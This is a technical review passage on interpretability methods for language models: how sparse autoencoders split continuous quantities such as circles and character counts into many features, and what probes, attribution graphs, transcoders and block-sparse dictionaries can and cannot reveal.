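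## Tests of sparse dictionaries on continuous quantities

A curve bends through several dimensions, and each feature in a sparse dictionary is a single direction, so the dictionary needs a group of features to represent the curve. How the dictionary divides the curve among those features determines whether a researcher who inspects them one by one would notice the curve.

### Capture and tiling

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder W, which turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, and a dictionary D, which has one direction of length 1 for each feature. Training adjusts both to minimize, on average,

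$$\lVert x-zD\rVert^2+\lambda R(z),\qquad z=\text{ReLU}(xW)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. R(z) measures how much activity the reconstruction uses, for example as the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how heavily that activity is penalized. A variant called TopK has no such penalty and keeps only the k strongest features on each input.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways a dictionary can rebuild a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the curve's subspace, and their strengths vary with the quantity. In tiling, each feature is active on only one stretch of the curve, and other features cover the rest. The number of features needed for capture depends on how many dimensions the curve occupies, while the number of tiles depends on the curve's length and how finely the dictionary divides it.

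A circle shows why training can lead to tiling. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so reaching every point of a circle centered on zero takes at least three directions. Adding more directions reduces the activity needed for the reconstruction but doesn't make it more accurate. The table gives the average sum of strengths for a circle of radius 1, assuming that the features are evenly spaced and that each point is reconstructed exactly from the two nearest ones.

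| Features around the circle | Average sum of strengths |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on such a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as the features divided the circle more finely, and leveled off only after dozens of features. Twenty-four features describe the circle no better than four, but each of the twenty-four looks like a detector for a narrow range of angles.

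### Artificial data with known shapes

To study many curves at once, Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i)$$

S is the small set of manifolds present in the input, mᵢ is a position on manifold i, and fᵢ gives the vector for that position. For a sentence about a cold Tuesday, the model might add a point on a temperature curve to a point on the circle of weekdays. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, the model becomes the usual sum of features. The researchers use the model because they can prove things about it, and do not claim that real networks follow it.

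Their theorem gives conditions under which capture works for a manifold that occupies k dimensions. Some k features in the dictionary must span exactly those dimensions, every two features in the dictionary must have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), and the whole dictionary must rebuild the manifold with a small error. Those k features alone then rebuild it with an error of similar size. The similarity limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, like Haiku's character count.

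These are demanding conditions. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) object that the theorem assumes a spanning group of features that Bhalla and colleagues did not find in a language model. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with a procedure that picks features one at a time, each time taking the one that best matches the part of the input not yet reconstructed. The similarity limit also rules out tiling, because neighboring tiles point in similar directions. With eight tiles evenly spaced around a circle, neighbors have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The theorem therefore describes when capture would succeed but does not show whether training produces it.

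Bhalla and colleagues next trained TopK dictionaries on artificial data. They took six versions each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) and gave each of the 48 a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. The dictionaries had 512 features, with 3 to 25 active at a time. To measure how well a dictionary captured a shape, they selected the few features whose directions best explained it and checked how much of the shape those features alone could rebuild.

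The dictionaries captured the shapes best with about four active features. With fewer, unrelated shapes had to share features, and with many more, several redundant features fired for each point. Even the best setting may still be inadequate, because four of these shapes together occupy between 10 and 11 dimensions on average, more than four active features can span. The test was also mild in that the space could have held all 48 shapes, which occupy 126 dimensions in total, without overlap. A language model probably has to represent far more than its dimensions can hold that way.

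### Five kinds of dictionary on Llama

The same researchers then studied the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens of text. The types differ mainly in how they limit feature activity. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the researchers analyzed the dictionaries that explained more than 85 percent of the variance in the activations.

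None of the five types captured the curves compactly. The reconstruction of a curve kept improving as the researchers allowed more features, even when the features far outnumbered the dimensions the curve occupies. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. Each region of the curve has several overlapping features, and the whole curve often has ten times as many features as dimensions. The ban on negative strengths explains only a small part of this excess, because it requires at most two features per dimension, one for each sign.

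Dilution differs from shattering, the researchers' term for the cleanest form of tiling, in which the features barely overlap and only one or a few fire at any point. The features for years are less tidy. Some respond to a decade, as a tile would, but most dictionaries also had features that respond to the last digit. These fire once every ten years, so each covers many separate stretches of the curve. Someone who saw only the strongest examples of such a feature might describe it as "years ending in 7" and miss that it is part of a representation of time.

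Different dictionaries also divided the same curve differently. Their feature directions matched poorly overall, but the dictionaries agreed well when the researchers compared only the activity on one curve. The curve is therefore a more reproducible finding than the individual features that cover it. Dividing a curve into features may also explain some failures of steering, in which researchers strengthen one feature to change a model's behavior. Strengthening one feature alone pushes the activation off the curve, because moving along the curve would require weakening that feature and strengthening the next.

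### Regrouping the pieces

If a dictionary has scattered a curve over many features, a researcher needs a way to find which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues had used similarity of direction to find the circles of weekdays, months and years. This method can miss features that belong together, because features that capture a subspace may be perpendicular to one another, and tiles on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions.

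Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which features fire together. They set sᵢ to 1 when feature i is active and to −1 when it is not, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The number hᵢ accounts for how often a feature fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two features go together after accounting for all the others, since two features may fire together only because each tends to accompany a third. Capture should produce positive couplings within a group because its features work together, while shattering should produce negative ones because a tile's neighbors are silent when it is active. The couplings are strong in both cases, so the method groups features by the size of their couplings and ignores the sign.

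The researchers compared five measures on nine Llama features, three each for colors, weekdays and temperatures. Ising couplings clearly separated the three groups, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, but similarity of direction did not. This is a very small test, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has compared the grouping methods on shared data with known answers. A larger search, without labels, recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, and found a curve nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

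Shi and colleagues also object that a coupling of zero means two features are independent, given the rest, only if every pattern of firing is possible. A TopK dictionary always has exactly k active features, so whenever one switches on, another must switch off, even if the two are unrelated. The objection applies less strictly to the unlabeled search on Llama, which used a variant that fixes the number of active features only on average.

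Bhalla and colleagues call such regrouping "a workaround, not a solution." It works best for capture and shattering, where couplings within a group are consistently positive or negative. It works less well for dilution, which the researchers found in all five types of dictionary. Diluted features have both positive and negative couplings, and some take part in several curves, which makes the groups less distinct.

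### What a larger dictionary adds

A natural response to an incomplete dictionary is to train a larger one. Michaud and colleagues asked whether the extra features would represent new concepts or only divide the old curves more finely. In their model, concept i appears in a fraction pᵢ of inputs, the dictionary assigns nᵢ features to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the remaining loss. Training has to divide N features so as to minimize

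$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

A yes-or-no concept needs only one feature, so if all concepts were yes-or-no, a dictionary with N features would learn the N most common ones. For a continuous quantity represented as a curve, the dictionary can keep adding features, each of which reduces the loss a little further. If the quantity is common, one more feature for it may reduce the total loss more than the first feature for a rare concept.

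Suppose that the ith most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that n features reduce a curve's loss to 1/n^β. In one simulation, the most common concept was a curve, all others were yes-or-no concepts, and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts. A β of 0.05 gives about this result, because once the curve has about 97 million features, adding another to it reduces the loss by the same amount as adding a feature for a new concept.

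If every concept is a curve with the same β, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N when α is less than β, but only as N to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α) when β is less than α. With the same values as before, α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger would find about five times as many concepts and use twice as many features per concept on average.

Michaud and colleagues do not know which case applies to real dictionaries. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, low enough to cause runaway tiling. But when they let the points' distance from the center vary between 0.5 and 2, the dictionaries stopped at about two features per dimension and did not tile the shape. This result is their strongest argument against runaway tiling, because they consider varying distances more realistic, given that features in networks vary in intensity.

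The encoder may explain the difference. A feature fires when the activation's projection onto its encoder direction exceeds a threshold. On a circle of radius 1, a feature with a threshold of 0.87 fires within 30 degrees of that direction. At radius 2 the same feature fires within 64 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. With a fixed threshold, the stretch of the curve that a feature covers therefore depends on intensity.

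Their estimate of α is less convincing. They measured how quickly firing rates fall from common to rare features in published dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and took α to be roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these measurements would make α negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless case. Firing rates are also a doubtful guide to α, because tiling itself replaces one common concept with many rarer features.

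A more direct check is to look for many features that point in nearly the same direction. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 features whose similarity to their nearest neighbor exceeded 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined further, those neighbors never fired in 250 million tokens. This makes it unlikely that millions of features are packed along a few simple curves. It does not rule out ordinary tiling, because neighboring features spaced evenly around a circle exceed 0.97 similarity only when there are at least 26 of them. The features for Haiku's character count, for instance, reappeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although Gurnee and colleagues saw some of them split according to line width.

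Other evidence suggests that larger dictionaries do add concepts. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of basic features, and that a larger dictionary recovers more of them, beginning with the most common. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in every larger one. The largest dictionaries also best recovered known categories, such as cities and biological species, at both broad and narrow levels.

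This is good evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only split what smaller ones contain, but weaker evidence about curves. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Four evenly spaced tiles on a circle put every point within 45 degrees of a tile, so a finer tiling would match a coarser one by this test. When the researchers compared the features' activity, which is harder for a redivided curve to match, 60 to 66 percent of the features still persisted. Their theorem about recovery also assumes that the active features can take every combination of strengths, which the features that make up a curve cannot do because one underlying value sets all their strengths.

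### Whether a complete dictionary exists

Some researchers have hoped to catalog all of a model's features so that people could check each one for signs of danger. This plan requires the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis to be true and each direction to have a meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Together, these claims are often called the strong feature hypothesis.

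One argument against sparse dictionaries is that a model can have knowledge with no direction of its own. A chess program has to follow the rule for how knights move, but it need not contain a feature for that rule, which may exist only in the combined behavior of many circuits. A program may also use internal variables that correspond to nothing in the input or output, such as a counter for how often it has repeated a step. A catalog that describes each feature by the texts that activate it would list the counter without explaining it.

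Another argument concludes that no dictionary can list every variable in a model, even if each variable has a direction. For example, a model could have a thousand animal features in a space of only 50 dimensions, which stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Circuits that store facts about elephants read the elephant direction, while circuits that work out whether an animal will fit through a door read the size direction. The activation for an elephant equals both the elephant vector and the sum of the elephant's attributes, so adding up all 1,050 features gives twice the activation.

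A dictionary could halve every strength to make the sum correct, but the circuit for elephant facts would then seem to take half its input from the elephant feature and half from 50 attributes, and a circuit that reads size would seem to depend on a thousand animals. A dictionary of animals alone makes the elephant circuit simple and the size circuit complicated, and a dictionary of attributes alone does the opposite.

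A critic can answer that the attributes are the real features and an elephant is only a common combination of them. If no direction represents elephants separately from their attributes, the model indeed cannot distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. But this doesn't make the circuit for elephant facts any simpler to describe. The dispute is about whether "feature" should mean an independent part from which activations can be built, as the critic holds, or a quantity that later circuits read, as in the original argument. Different circuits may read the same activation in different ways.

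The example is imaginary, but curves make it plausible. One circuit might respond to a particular range of character counts, as a tile does, while another might rotate the whole curve to compare it with the line width. The first circuit would be easier to describe with tiles, and the second with the coordinates of the curve's subspace.

A curve can also arise from separate one-dimensional features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how a network can save space by giving correlated features overlapping directions, so that their interference strengthens the signal. Shi and colleagues cite the paper for an example in which compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features produces a circle of months. In such a network, a dictionary with twelve entries for the months would be correct, not a failed attempt to capture a circle. This account fits well with the seven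 separate clusters that Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays. It is a less natural explanation for the character count, where neighboring values blur into one another.

### Two descriptions of one curve

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten character-count features and the curve as two correct descriptions of the same object, and they take the same view of computation. A boundary head's comparison of the count with the line width can be described either as a set of connections between features or as one curve rotating relative to another.

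The researchers also give a practical argument for dictionaries. Their early attempts with probes and patching failed because they did not know that the count and the line width were separate quantities, or that the model represents the width only at the newline. They also began by probing for a single direction rather than a curve. Using the dictionary required none of this knowledge. Dozens of its features seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their differences became clear only when the researchers plotted them against known counts in artificial text. Still, the dictionary helped them work out where to look, which they had to know before they could search for the curve.

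The complexity tax is the extra complexity of a description that stops at that point. Suppose ten features represent the count and ten represent the line width. Describing how one head compares them takes a table of up to 100 connections, and another head with a different offset needs another table. If curves represent the two quantities instead, each head needs one rotation, and the heads differ only in the angle. The table may be accurate, but it doesn't show that all its entries follow from one rule.

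This reply is persuasive for line breaks, where the researchers had both descriptions and could check them against each other. It is less reassuring for quantities that nobody has thought of. Someone who has only the pieces does not know whether a simpler description exists, so they cannot tell how much of the complexity comes from the model and how much from the dictionary.

### Rebuilding activations and explaining operations

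Because a sparse autoencoder trains on the activations alone, it may assign many features to something that doesn't affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Dan Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary dictionary assigned 593 features to the direction with the most variance at one site. Replacing the activation along that direction with values from other inputs did not change the model's function, except at the first position in the text. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output assigned two features to the same direction.

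Poor reconstruction isn't a reliable sign of a curve either. In measurements on Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of the variance fell as dictionaries grew, but the fitted trend leveled off at about 19 percent. Curves don't necessarily explain this remainder. If a dictionary covers a circle with tiles and uses one at a time, doubling the number of tiles cuts the squared error to about a quarter, so enough tiles can make the error as small as one likes. Shi and colleagues therefore caution that curvature alone does not imply a permanent error.

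A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining the operation the model performs on them. Suppose a model adds two angles, and a dictionary covers each angle with 20 tiles. The dictionary then describes the addition as a table with 400 entries, each giving the output tiles for one pair of input tiles. This table will be accurate whether the model rotates one angle by the other or has memorized every answer. Any function of two quantities fits into such a table once the tiles are fine enough, so we can't tell from the fit alone which procedure the model uses. Transcoders are trained to reproduce the operation itself, but they too can represent a smooth operation as a long list of separate cases.

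## What probes and attribution can show

A probe reads one chosen quantity directly from the activations, so it does not require dividing a curve into features. Attribution assigns shares of the output to neurons or features. Both methods are easiest to interpret when one part of a network has a large effect of its own, and harder when a quantity lies on a curve or is the sum of many small contributions.

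### Good scores on curved codes

A linear probe predicts the character count from Haiku's activations with an R² of 0.985, even though the count lies on a curve. Such a high score is therefore weak evidence about the shape of a representation. To illustrate this, the table gives the R² of the best linear probe for 150 counts in three hypothetical layouts without noise.

| Layout of the 150 counts | R² of linear probe |
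|---|---|
| Evenly spaced along half a circle | 0.985 |
| Evenly spaced around a full circle | 0.61 |
| Ten turns around a circle, 15 counts per turn | 0.006 |

A probe gets the same R² on half a circle as on Haiku's curve. On the half circle, the probe uses only the horizontal coordinate, which barely changes near the two ends of the arc, so it estimates counts of 1 and 10 as about 15 and 16. R² obscures this failure because it averages over the whole range.

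Moving the activation along the probe's direction is also a poor way to change the count. Suppose a researcher starts at the middle of the arc and moves the activation along that direction until the probe's estimate falls to 15, the estimate it gives for a count of 1. The activation is now 41 percent too long, and a later layer that uses its angle would respond as if the count were 38.

Low scores can also mislead. In the third layout, a linear probe for the count scores very low, even though the position on the circle exactly determines the remainder when the count is divided by 15.

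### Choosing what to probe for

A circular probe suits the third layout better. A researcher chooses a quantity and a period, then fits the probe's two linear outputs to the sine and cosine of the quantity for that period. The two outputs are the coordinates of a point, and the angle of that point gives the position on the circle. Feucht and colleagues used such probes to look for circles of months and of sums in Llama. A probe with the wrong period can miss even a perfectly regular circle.

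Another design uses a separate probe for each value and assumes no particular shape. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 logistic probes on Haiku, one per character count, which together assign a probability to every possible count. Six dimensions captured 82 percent of the variance among the probes' weight vectors, which suggests a low-dimensional code. Each probe responded most to counts near its own and faintly to counts further away on either side, the ringing that theory predicts for a tightly packed curve. They then used the probes to study how attention heads transform the count. However, this design needs labeled examples for every value.

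Researchers must choose which quantity to look for before training any of these probes. Gurnee and colleagues' early probes for line breaks failed because they targeted quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width, and a better-shaped probe would have had the same problem.

### Readable quantities that a model may not need

Even the right quantity in the right shape may have no effect on the output. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested this on a task where they knew every relevant variable. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on balanced strings of brackets such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. In ([{}]), the depth, or number of open brackets, goes 1, 2, 3, 2,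 1, 0.

The main models used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They predicted the correct closing bracket at least 98.2 percent of the time, even when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back. Probes could read the depth and the distance between two brackets in the nested structure from the residual stream. The attention pattern showed a third variable, the position of the matching bracket, because the second layer's head attended almost entirely to that bracket.

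The probe's estimates of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values, but removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy on harder versions of the task. Removing a few distance directions had almost no effect. Removing random subspaces of the same size did substantial damage, so the interventions were strong enough to have an effect. Blocking the head's attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random position.

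The models can evidently do without the depth and distance directions at the places where Sharma and colleagues removed them, but this does not quite show that the models ignore depth and distance. In separate experiments, the researchers changed what the attention head reads and found that these directions help determine where it attends. The task also favors a sparse mechanism because a single earlier token determines the answer, so a model that has to combine several graded quantities may give a different result.

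In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) found that removing a single direction for depth reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Singh studied languages in which running counts determine which symbols can come next. With only one type of bracket, for instance, a model needs to know whether any brackets are open, but not which one it is closing. The difference between the tasks probably explains the opposite results. Depth is readable in both cases, but only an intervention shows how much the model depends on it.

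Distributed alignment search chooses directions by their effect on the model's output, so it tests from the start whether the model uses them. This method located the sums in Llama's arithmetic. Researchers must still specify which variables to look for.

### Small shares and flat gradients

Attribution can score every neuron's contribution to the output without a hypothesis about what any of them represents. A common method multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes.

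Suppose the correct answer's score leads its only rival's by 5, and 100 neurons each supply 0.05 of that lead. The attributions are correct and add up to 5. But the neurons all tie, so ranking them doesn't single any out, and any cutoff keeps all of them or none. Deleting one neuron reduces the lead to 4.95 and lowers the probability of the correct answer from 99.33 to 99.30 percent. A researcher would have to delete many of them together to see that the group matters, and the ranking doesn't show which neurons form a group.

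Deletion is even less informative when the parts can replace one another. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compares ways of ranking transcoder features, including deleting them one at a time. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect when deleted alone. After these, the deletion method had to rank the rest at random, and its circuits improved much more slowly than those chosen with gradients. The paper attributes this to redundancy among the features.

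Gradients have a different weakness when a computation is periodic. In modular addition, one wave's contribution to the score of a candidate c is cos(w(a + b − c)), and its gradient with respect to the first number is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\cos(w(a+b-c))=-w\sin(w(a+b-c))$$

At the correct answer, a + b − c is zero and the wave is at its peak, so its gradient with respect to both *a* and *b* is zero. A small change in either number barely changes the wave, but moving *a* by half a turn would change it from 1 to −1. First-order attribution extrapolates from the gradient, so it gives the two numbers no credit, although they completely determine the answer.

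This failure depends on which variable one differentiates. A network stores the angle s = w(a + b) as the coordinates cos s and sin s, and the wave's score for c is

$$\cos s\,\cos wc+\sin s\,\sin wc$$

The gradient with respect to the two coordinates is the vector (cos wc, sin wc). At the correct answer this equals the stored vector, so multiplying activation by gradient gives a total of 1, which is full credit. But the gradient points directly away from the circle's center, so it shows that a longer vector would raise the score but doesn't explain why this angle is better than nearby ones. How the credit is split between the coordinates also depends on the axes. At 30 degrees the coordinates get 0.75 and 0.25, but rotating the axes by 30 degrees would give all the credit to one coordinate.

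Two methods partly solve this problem. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a chosen baseline to the actual input. If the baseline for *a* is half a turn away, they correctly credit *a* with the full change of 2, but they require many more gradient calculations. A researcher can also attribute the difference between the correct answer's score and a rival's. The gradient is then usually nonzero, but its sign depends on the rival. Slightly increasing *a* widens the correct answer's lead over the candidate just below it and narrows its lead over the one just above.

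### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Attribution graphs make each step linear by replacing the MLP layers with transcoder features. In the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

The replacement is only approximate. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, with an average of 235 features active per token. To study a specific prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes for whatever the features failed to reconstruct. The resulting graph reproduces the model's output exactly, but it would do so even with a bad transcoder, because larger error nodes would make up the difference. Error nodes influence later features and the output but have no inputs, so tracing a computation backward stops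 when it reaches one.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure this gap. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that one can trace back to the prompt. In one example, a graph with ten million cross-layer features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With ordinary per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

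Because the graphs take the attention patterns as given, they also omit the comparison Haiku's boundary heads make between the character count and the line width. A graph can include only the information that such a head retrieves. Gurnee and colleagues had to study the heads' weights separately to find the comparison.

The form of the replacement features can add steps to a calculation. An ordinary feature applies a threshold to a sum of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues show that it therefore can't be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also being active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So a feature for all sums of 5 needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features in Haiku's graph provide.

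Each gated neuron in Llama multiplies two readings, which lets it detect some combinations of inputs that a single ordinary feature cannot. Suppose the first reading is positive when the first number is 1 and negative when it is 2, and the second reading is positive when the second number is 4 and negative when it is 3. Of the four possible pairs, only the two that sum to 5 give a positive product. A transcoder with ordinary features would have to represent this single step as several, so lookup features in a graph are weak evidence that the original neurons use a table.

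### Do the graphs follow the original computation?

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, distinguishes two ways a transcoder can fall short. It may compute the right output by a different method from the model's, or it may use the model's method but represent it in an unnecessarily complicated way. He considers the first problem more serious, and treats splitting a curve into many features as a case of the second.

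Olah gives the example of a network that computes the absolute value of each input with two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on this network usually learned the same two functions for each input. But when one data point made up 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder used a feature to recognize that point and produce its answer. The original network has no such mechanism. The transcoder learned it because one feature could then replace three. Olah removed the extra feature by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input.

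Training also rewards cross-layer transcoders for taking shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical network with a known circuit. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same results. If a model is asked which month comes six months after August, such a shortcut could lead directly to February and hide the intermediate sum, 8 + 6 = 14.

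Experiments on the original model can reveal such errors. Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature's influence on another in their graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature in the model. When they changed an activation in both the model and its replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for neighboring steps than for long chains.

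A graph may also be wrong because it includes only the features active on the original prompt. This is a serious limitation for continuous quantities. If an intervention moved Haiku's character count from 42 to 80, the features active at 42 should become inactive and others should become active, but a graph limited to the original features cannot represent this change.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied pairs of sparse autoencoders at neighboring layers of small Pythia models, where only the 16 or 32 strongest features are active at each token. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Features that became active or inactive accounted for most of the total change in feature activity.

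Li then selected the strongest features again after applying the graph's predicted changes. In one pair, this reduced the typical error in predicted feature activity from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But the more accurate activities gave worse predictions of the model's output. When Li put them back into the model in a grammar task, the error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

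This happens because a feature's strength jumps when it crosses the cutoff, even if the model's activation has barely changed. In the model, a change in the part of the activation that the features do not reconstruct cancels most of that jump. Some of the instability therefore comes from the dictionary rather than the model's computation. The instability was also much smaller in a pair of autoencoders that kept every positive feature, where the ordinary graph's error was 0.075. Li did not test transcoders, so these figures do not directly measure how reliable the graphs for Haiku are.

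### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 open transcoders with individual neurons and found that many features were close copies of a single neuron. A copy has nearly the same input and output directions as the neuron and is active on a subset of the tokens on which the neuron is active. The copies were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for over half of all feature activity in the later layers. If a transcoder found the hidden groups in a distributed computation, one would expect its features to combine many neurons instead.

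The copies also explained nearly all of the agreement between a transcoder and the original layer. In Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the two had a similarity of about 0.3. The copies alone also gave about 0.3, and the remaining features gave about 0.05. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were also copies.

The result holds for the best-understood example of distributed arithmetic, a layer of Llama 3.1 8B where 28 neurons compute sums. Most of the transcoder features that wrote to the subspace for the sum were copies of those neurons, and removing the copies' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. The transcoder found the right parts but kept them separate, so someone reading the graph would still have to discover that the parts' outputs add up to points on several circles.

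Transcoder features detected particular two-word phrases much better than single neurons did, and some combined two to four neurons into a clearer feature for the color red. But Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only strong activations, and they say they can't yet interpret diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons. Their low score for the remaining features is therefore weak evidence against such combinations, since a layer could compute with them even if its transcoder didn't represent them well.

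### Circuits made of plain neurons

The strongest evidence that distributed computation may be less of an obstacle comes from work that uses no dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after "The parents." They ranked neurons by attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the others to their average activations.

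About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing them eliminated almost all of that preference. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

The result depended on two choices. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that treats most nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and needs only one gradient calculation. Where a gated neuron multiplies two readings, RelP halves the gradient. Otherwise each reading would be credited with the whole product, and the attributions would add up to twice the output.

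Most of the tasks Arora and colleagues study involve discrete choices, such as singular or plural, the capital of a state, or the opposite of a word. Addition is the exception. On problems with numbers from 0 to 99, they found neurons for each possible last digit of the sum. These neurons' attributions were high when the sum ended in that digit and close to zero otherwise. Each neuron's share of the output was small. One of the best supplied 2.4 percent when the sum ended in 1 and 0.04 percent otherwise, and the largest share for any last digit was 3.67 percent. Neurons for the tens digit were less distinct, and Arora and colleagues suggest that they may be estimating the overall size of the sum.

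To find these neurons, the researchers labeled the problems by last digit and looked for neurons whose attributions separated the groups. The neurons' automatic descriptions rarely mentioned this role. For example, the description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 was about years like 2017. Without the labels, a reader of the circuit could easily have missed what the neurons had in common.

The study measured how many neurons are enough for agreement but did not measure this for addition, so it does not show how small a circuit for a continuous quantity can be. The 28 addition neurons suggest that such a circuit can be quite small, although their outputs still have to be summed to give the answer. A computation can therefore be sparse, involving few neurons, and still be distributed among them.

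The findings of Arora and colleagues are therefore evidence against the idea that language models usually spread each computation over many thousands of neurons. The findings do not show how often a small group of neurons computes something that no single neuron in it represents. Even for a choice between two verb forms, the circuit had about 200 neurons, which the researchers consider too many for a person to interpret easily. Recovering 80 percent of the model's preference took about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons. The researchers conclude that the field needs principled ways to group neurons, which attribution scores alone do not provide.

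## Methods that use curves, subspaces or weights as the unit

Several newer methods use a unit larger than a neuron or a single direction. They can treat the whole circle that represents the weekdays, or the matrix that acts on it, as a single item in the description. Researchers have tried few of these methods on computations like addition or character counting, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

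### Dictionaries of subspaces

A block-sparse featurizer is a dictionary whose entries are small subspaces instead of single directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, designed it for activations that fit the model of Bhalla and colleagues, in which each activation is a sum of points from a few curves or surfaces. Each entry, or block, is a matrix D whose rows are a few directions, often three. In the version with perpendicular directions, the featurizer projects the activation x onto every block, keeps the k blocks with the longest projections, and adds those projections up. Apart from a learned scale factor, this gives

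$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g,\qquad z_g=x D_g^{\top}$$

where S is the set of blocks it keeps. The length of z measures how strongly a concept is present, and its direction gives the position on the curve. If one block held the circle of weekdays, Monday and Thursday would have equal lengths and different directions. The coordinates can be negative, so two directions are enough for a circle, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder needs at least three.

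On artificial sums of known shapes, the best-matching block recovered an average of 93 to 97 percent of a shape's variation, compared with 53 percent for an ordinary autoencoder's best-matching feature. This comparison favors blocks, because no single direction can rebuild a circle. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) made a fairer comparison by also regrouping the ordinary features after training. Its data had 128 shapes, half of them straight lines, with four present in each sample. The table gives the average share of a shape's variation that each method recovered.

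| Method | Shapes appear independently | Shapes tend to appear together |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Features regrouped by principal components | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Features regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| One block | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping recovers much of the loss when the shapes are independent, but when the shapes are correlated, it can merge features from different ones. Blocks do not have this problem.

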